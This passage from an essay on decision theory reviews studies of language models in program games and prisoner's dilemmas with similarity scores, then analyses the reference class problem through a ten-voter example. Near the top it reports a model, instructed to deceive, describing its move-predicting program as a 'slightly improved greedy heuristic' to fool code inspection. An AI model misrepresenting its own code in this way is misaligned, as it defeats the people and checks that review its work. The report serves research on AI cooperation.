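Other results suggest that the models came to rely less on reading code than on remembering past moves. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of the model Kimi K2 write new programs over ten rounds of competition, showing them the opponent's previous program each time. The programs examined the opponent's current code most in the first round and much less afterwards. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they also became simpler as the models settled on variants of tit-for-tat.

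Some of the models were instructed to deceive when it helped them. In a coin-collecting game, one of these planned a program that predicted the opponent's next move, and told whoever wrote the code to describe it as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". A program that judges similarity by comments and function names would be easy to fool this way, whereas a proof about what the code does would not depend on them. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes a middle course, using a language model as an approximate interpreter of the opponent's code. This avoids the search for proofs but loses the guarantee they provide.

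#### Telling a model how similar its opponent is

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave language models a similarity score but no code. Nine models played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma after being told that they and the other player were, for example, 70% similar. The researchers varied the score from 0% to 100% in steps of ten and collected ten answers at each level. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

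Six of the nine models always defected at a similarity score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, and GPT-4o gave a mix of answers at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80%, where it did so 70% of the time, and never cooperated at 100%. In their written reasoning, some models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and compared expected payoffs. Others, including GPT-5.4 mini, treated the other player as a separate decision-maker they couldn't influence, so they defected even when the score was 100%.

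In the game with thresholds, a player who becomes less cooperative changes the number that her opponent observes. Here the score is already fixed when the model chooses, so defecting changes neither the score nor what the other player sees. A CDT agent would defect at every score, as Kundu and colleagues note. The six models that cooperated were therefore reasoning more like EDT or FDT agents, at least in what they wrote.

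Kundu and colleagues describe that reasoning with a new kind of equilibrium. Each player assumes that if she departs from the current strategy, the other will depart in the same way with probability $b$ and otherwise keep the current strategy. This gives the ordinary equilibrium when $b$ is 0 and the reasoning of exact copies when $b$ is 1. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium of this kind when $b$ is above one half. So $b$ has the same role as $w$. The concept takes the value of $b$ as given, so it describes what an agent should do if she trusts the score, but not whether she should trust it.

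The models often trusted the score too easily. When the researchers told them which set of test questions it came from, it made little difference whether the questions concerned moral dilemmas, scientific knowledge or personality. Two of the sets consisted of random die rolls and coin tosses, which carry no information about how anyone plays. Of the five models in this part of the study, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised that such a score is noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when it reached 100%. Some models also cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

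Kundu and colleagues then computed real scores for each pair of models in two ways. The first score was usually the share of questions on which the two models gave the same answer. For the second, each model read the other's answers and explanations and estimated how similar they were. The models then played the game with these scores. The table shows the average payoff, where mutual defection gives 1 and mutual cooperation gives 2.

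| Source of the questions | Score from matching answers | Score from the models' own estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Expert-level exam | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The last row is the most telling because it shows that the same two models can count as similar or different depending on how similarity is measured, and that the advice changes accordingly. The models gave very different answers to the exam questions, and when the score reflected this they almost always defected. When they read each other's explanations instead, they judged one another to be quite similar and mostly cooperated.

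A high score also doesn't show that two models will make the same choice in the game. On every set of questions except the exam, the scores between the five models ranged from 62% to 99%, including those of GPT-5.4 mini, which defected whatever its score was. A model that cooperates because it reads "85% similar" as an 85% chance of matching GPT-5.4 mini gets the worst payoff in the game. The two models agree about moral dilemmas and personality questions, but they disagree about whether another player's similarity is a reason to cooperate.

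## Ten voters and the choice of reference class

Yudkowsky and Soares describe ten people who must each decide whether to spend $1,000 to get into a voting booth. Each receives $1,000,000 only if all ten vote. If they all know that everyone in the group follows CDT, nobody votes, unless each was convinced from the start that the other nine would. FDT agents recognise that their decisions aren't independent. Each expects the others to reason as she does, so all ten vote and each gains $999,000.

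The example stipulates that all ten follow FDT. A voter without that information has to work out which of the other nine, if any, are deciding with her. Let $s$ be the probability that a given one of them is linked to her, so that he votes if her function returns "vote". Suppose that the links are independent and that unlinked people stay at home, which makes $s$ the degree of dependence $w$ for each person. Staying at home is worth nothing, and voting is worth, in dollars,

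$$1{,}000{,}000\,s^9 - 1{,}000$$

She should vote if $s^9$ is above 0.001, which means $s$ must be above about 0.46. With one other player, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma, $s$ only had to be above 0.001. If 99 others had to vote, $s$ would need to be above 0.93.

She might estimate $s$ as the share of people in some group who reason about such choices as she does. Suppose the other nine voters all belong to her reading group on decision theory, went to her university and live in her town, and that the shares in those groups are 90%, 50% and 30%.

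| Group | $s$ | Chance that all nine are linked | Expected prize | After the cost of voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading group | 0.9 | 38.7% | $387,000 | $386,000 |
| University | 0.5 | 0.2% | $1,950 | $950 |
| Town | 0.3 | 0.002% | $20 | –$980 |

One of the ten voters should vote if she thinks of the other nine as readers or graduates, but stay at home if she thinks of the same nine people as neighbours.

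### The same problem in probability

Probability theory has long had a similar difficulty, the reference class problem. Suppose a woman smokes, runs marathons and lives in Japan. Smokers, marathon runners and residents of Japan live to 80 at different rates, so her chance of reaching 80 seems to depend on which group we put her in.

Philosophers usually raise this against the view that a probability is a frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of all the main interpretations of probability face it:

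- If a probability is a frequency, we must say in which class.
- If it is the share of equally possible cases that are favourable, it depends on how we divide the possibilities into cases.
- If it is the degree to which evidence supports a claim, it depends on which evidence we use.
- If it is the tendency of a kind of set-up to produce an outcome, it depends on what kind of set-up this is, and any set-up belongs to many kinds.
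- If it is a person's degree of confidence, and her confidence should follow known frequencies, she has to choose which ones.

Some accounts of probability avoid the reference class problem, such as the view that a person's degrees of confidence only have to be consistent with one another. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories, because they don't make clear why probabilities should guide what we do. A voter who may give $s$ any value she likes can justify either voting or staying at home.

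He separates the question of what the probability really is from the question of which probability to use. He thinks the first goes away if we treat every probability as relative to some condition. Then $s$ is 0.9 given that the others are in the reading group and 0.3 given that they live in the town, and it has no value apart from such conditions. He concedes that the second question remains, and the voter has to answer it before voting.

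### Three usual answers

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. Here that is the reading group, if its record is good enough. But narrow classes are small, so estimates from them are imprecise. If she has observed ten members and nine reasoned as she did, the true share could easily be anywhere from 60% to 98%, which puts the expected prize between $10,000 and $834,000. She should vote at either end of that range, so the rule works here.

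The rule fails when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Suppose that 70% of engineers and 30% of people in her town reason as she does, and that the other nine voters are all engineers from her town, a group nobody has studied. The expected prize is $40,000 using the first figure and $20 using the second, and the rule gives no way to choose between them.

A second answer is that the voter should use all her evidence. She knows the others' ages, jobs and opinions, and it would be odd to ignore any of this. But if she defines the class by all of it, the class contains only these nine people, who have never faced this vote before. The literal FDT formula has the same problem, because its labels contain an agent's whole history.

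The third answer is to start from a prior, a probability distribution she holds before looking at the data, and let the data revise it. She could treat the town's 30% as if it were $k$ extra observations of reading-group members, of whom 30% reasoned as she does. The chance that the next member is linked to her is then $(9 + 0.3k)/(10 + k)$, and each linked member she supposes makes the next one more likely. The chance that all nine are linked is

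$$\prod_{i=0}^{8} \frac{9 + 0.3k + i}{10 + k + i}$$

If $k$ is 10, the expected prize is about $24,000. If $k$ is 100, it is about $150. She should vote if $k$ is 38 or less and stay at home if it is higher. This method always gives an answer, but instead of choosing a class she now has to choose $k$, which measures how much she thinks the town tells her about the reading group. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues more generally that treating probabilities as degrees of confidence doesn't solve the problem, because we still need to know which objective considerations should constrain our confidence.

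Instead of picking one class, the voter can do better by averaging over all three in the table. Suppose she gives each a one-in-three chance of being the right guide. The average of the three expected prizes is about $130,000, so she should vote. She must average the prizes, not the values of $s$. The average $s$ is 0.57, which would give an expected prize of only $6,000, because that calculation ignores the fact that if the reading group is the right guide, it is the right guide to all nine people at once. With a single twin this made no difference, since the gain from cooperating was proportional to $w$.

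With these payoffs, she should vote if there is at least a 0.26% chance that the reading group is the right guide. So a voter with a lot to gain and little to lose can often act sensibly without settling the reference class problem. If the prize were $10,000, the chance would have to be at least about 26%, and she would need to justify her weights.

One could also define the right class as one in which the probability is the same in every part, however the class is divided. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that nobody can find or even verify such a class with finite data and computation, because there are too many ways to divide the data. It also argues that when someone makes predictions about many individuals at once, statistical tools can reduce the problem efficiently, although they can't solve it for one individual. Somebody who advised thousands of groups of voters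 could check her estimates of $s$ against the results, overall and in many subgroups. The voter can't do this, because she has only one group and one vote.

### Frequencies and dependence

A decision is the output of many functions, just as an event belongs to many reference classes. Someone who votes may be computing "vote if the expected gain is positive", "do what the neighbours do" or "always do one's civic duty". Choosing among these descriptions means choosing a level of abstraction. As with reference classes, a narrow choice leaves few other cases and a broad one includes irrelevant ones.

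The analogy fails because a reference class provides a frequency. An agent using FDT needs to know what would be different if her function had returned something else, and she can't learn that from a frequency.

The voting example partly hides this difference. Suppose that unlinked people vote with probability $q$ instead of staying at home. If she votes, each of the others votes with probability $s + (1-s)q$, so voting is worth

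$$1{,}000{,}000\,\big(s + (1-s)q\big)^9 - 1{,}000$$

If she stays at home, she gets nothing whatever the others do. So if nobody is linked to her but 90% of people vote anyway, voting is worth $386,000, the same as when $s$ was 0.9 and $q$ was zero. A CDT agent who knows this votes too. Yudkowsky and Soares allow this exception for CDT agents who are already convinced that the other nine will vote, but an agent doesn't need to be very convinced, since any $q$ above 0.46 is enough. A smaller $q$ can also be enough if some voters are linked to her. With an $s$ of 0.3, which was too low when $q$ was zero, voting pays if $q$ is above about 0.23.

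We can separate the two by changing one rule. Suppose that each person receives the prize if the *other* nine vote, whether or not she votes herself. Her vote now helps the other nine and does nothing for her own prize. Compared with staying at home, voting gains her

$$1{,}000{,}000\,\Big[\big(s + (1-s)q\big)^9 - \big((1-s)q\big)^9\Big] - 1{,}000$$

If $s$ is 0.9 and $q$ is zero, she gains $386,000 by voting. If $s$ is zero and $q$ is 0.9, she loses $1,000. But if she has always voted until now, she would have seen each of the others vote 90% of the time in either case. Even the best reference class would give her only that 90%, so an FDT agent would still not know whether to vote.

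One proposed solution to the reference class problem does deal with dependence. *The propensity theory* (2007), published in the same issue of *Synthese* as Hájek's article, claims to solve the problem by using Judea Pearl's approach to causality to restate the view that probabilities are tendencies. This would suit FDT, which already borrows Pearl's graphs. With the right graph, the voter would ask which features of the other nine make their decisions vary with hers, rather than which groups they belong to. Living in the same town would probably not be one of those features. But she would first have to draw the graph, and nobody has a method for finding its non-causal links.

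### Which past decisions to count

A voter who has known the others for years could ignore groups and look at how often each has made the same choice as she did. Suppose she has faced 100 decisions in common with each of the other nine and agreed with each on 88. If she takes 0.88 as her estimate of $s$, the expected prize is about $316,000.

But perhaps 80 of those decisions were easy, such as whether to take $100 or $1, and they agreed on every one. The other 20 required them to think about what somebody else would do, and they agreed on only eight, which gives an $s$ of 0.4 and an expected prize of $262. She still has to choose a reference class, though it is now a class of problems instead of people. The same difficulty arose when language models played the prisoner's dilemma with similarity scores, since the scores depended on which questions the researchers used.

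She could include every problem and give more weight to those where agreement is surprising. If a linked person always gives her answer and an unlinked one gives it with probability $r$, each agreement multiplies the odds that he is linked by $1/r$. If 99% of people get the easy problems right, 80 agreements on them slightly more than double the odds. If unlinked people are evenly split on each hard problem, eight agreements on hard problems multiply the odds by 256.

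This is a better use of the record, but $r$ is a frequency in some class, and her conclusion depends on which class she chooses. Suppose she starts out 5% confident that each person is linked to her, and they have agreed on eight hard problems out of eight. If $r$ is 0.5, as it might be among the general public, she should be 93% confident, and the expected prize is $525,000. If $r$ is 0.8, as it might be among people with her education, she should be 24% confident, and the expected prize is about $2.50.

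A perfect record of agreement can also be uninformative about the choice an agent is considering. Suppose ten CDT agents have faced the original vote 50 times and all stayed at home each time. One of them then reads about FDT and concludes that the other nine will do whatever she does. She votes alone and loses $1,000. She had never voted before, so the record couldn't show what the others would do if she did.

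### Learning by testing

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, propose a theory of learning that requires an agent to try such things out. The agent faces a long series of decision problems. Each time, she chooses an option and estimates the reward she will get. She also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. She tests a hypothesis by doing what it recommends. Its record is the total, over the set $M$ of rounds in which she tested it, of the reward $r_t$ she received minus the reward $h_t$ it promised:

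$$\sum_{t \in M} (r_t - h_t)$$

The theory sets two requirements for her. In the long run, her estimates must not on average be higher than the rewards she gets. And if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than she expects, she may go on rejecting it only if its record gets worse without limit. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a computer can meet both requirements by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, the highest bidder determines what the agent does, and a hypothesis whose predictions are repeatedly too high runs out of money to bid with.

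This gives the voter a new way to deal with reference classes. One hypothesis might recommend voting whoever the others are, and predict $386,000. Another might predict that sum only when the others are from the reading group, and make no prediction otherwise. If voting with people from the town keeps failing, the first hypothesis loses credibility and the second doesn't. The voter doesn't have to decide in advance which past votes are relevant, because each hypothesis comes with its own class and testing discredits the ones that fail. She only has to decide which hypotheses to consider, and the theory usually includes all those that a computer can evaluate within a given time limit.

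Oesterheld and colleagues treat randomness in a similar way. Suppose an option pays $1 or nothing in each round, depending on a digit of π too remote to calculate. Its payoffs count as random, with an average of 50 cents, if no efficient rule for choosing rounds in advance selects rounds with a different average. This is close to the demand that no division of a class should change the probability, but it covers only divisions the agent could compute. An agent who meets the theory's two demands learns to average at least 50 cents a round when such an option is available.

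However, all these guarantees hold only in the long run. The theory allows an agent to bet badly on digits of π at first, as long as she eventually learns, so it can't guide somebody who will vote only once. And after any finite number of votes, some hypotheses will fit the past equally well but disagree about the next group.

The theory also doesn't give FDT the distinction it needs between voters whose choices depend on the agent's reasoning and voters who would have voted anyway. The agent learns from the rewards that follow her choices, so she can learn that voting is the better choice without learning which kind of voters the others are. Oesterheld and colleagues say that in problems like Newcomb's, their agents generally choose what EDT recommends. They also say that, as far as they know, decision theorists have no formal account of how to assign the conditional probabilities that such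 problems require, so followers of EDT have to choose a reference class too.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when two agents who both learn this way play a game repeatedly, they can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each more than she could guarantee by always making the same move. Each cares only about the current round, so neither is influenced by fear of retaliation. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, they may learn to cooperate together in almost every round or to defect together in almost every round, and their rate of agreement is close to 100% in both cases.

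Something similar could happen to ten voters. If they are identical learners with identical histories, they all test voting in the same round, all receive the prize, and keep voting. If they are different learners who each independently test voting in 1% of rounds, then when one tests, the chance that the other nine are also testing is one in $10^{18}$. Each learns that voting loses $1,000 and stays home. In both groups, the members act alike in most rounds, but somebody who takes one member's place and votes gains $999,000 in the first group and almost certainly loses $1,000 in the second.
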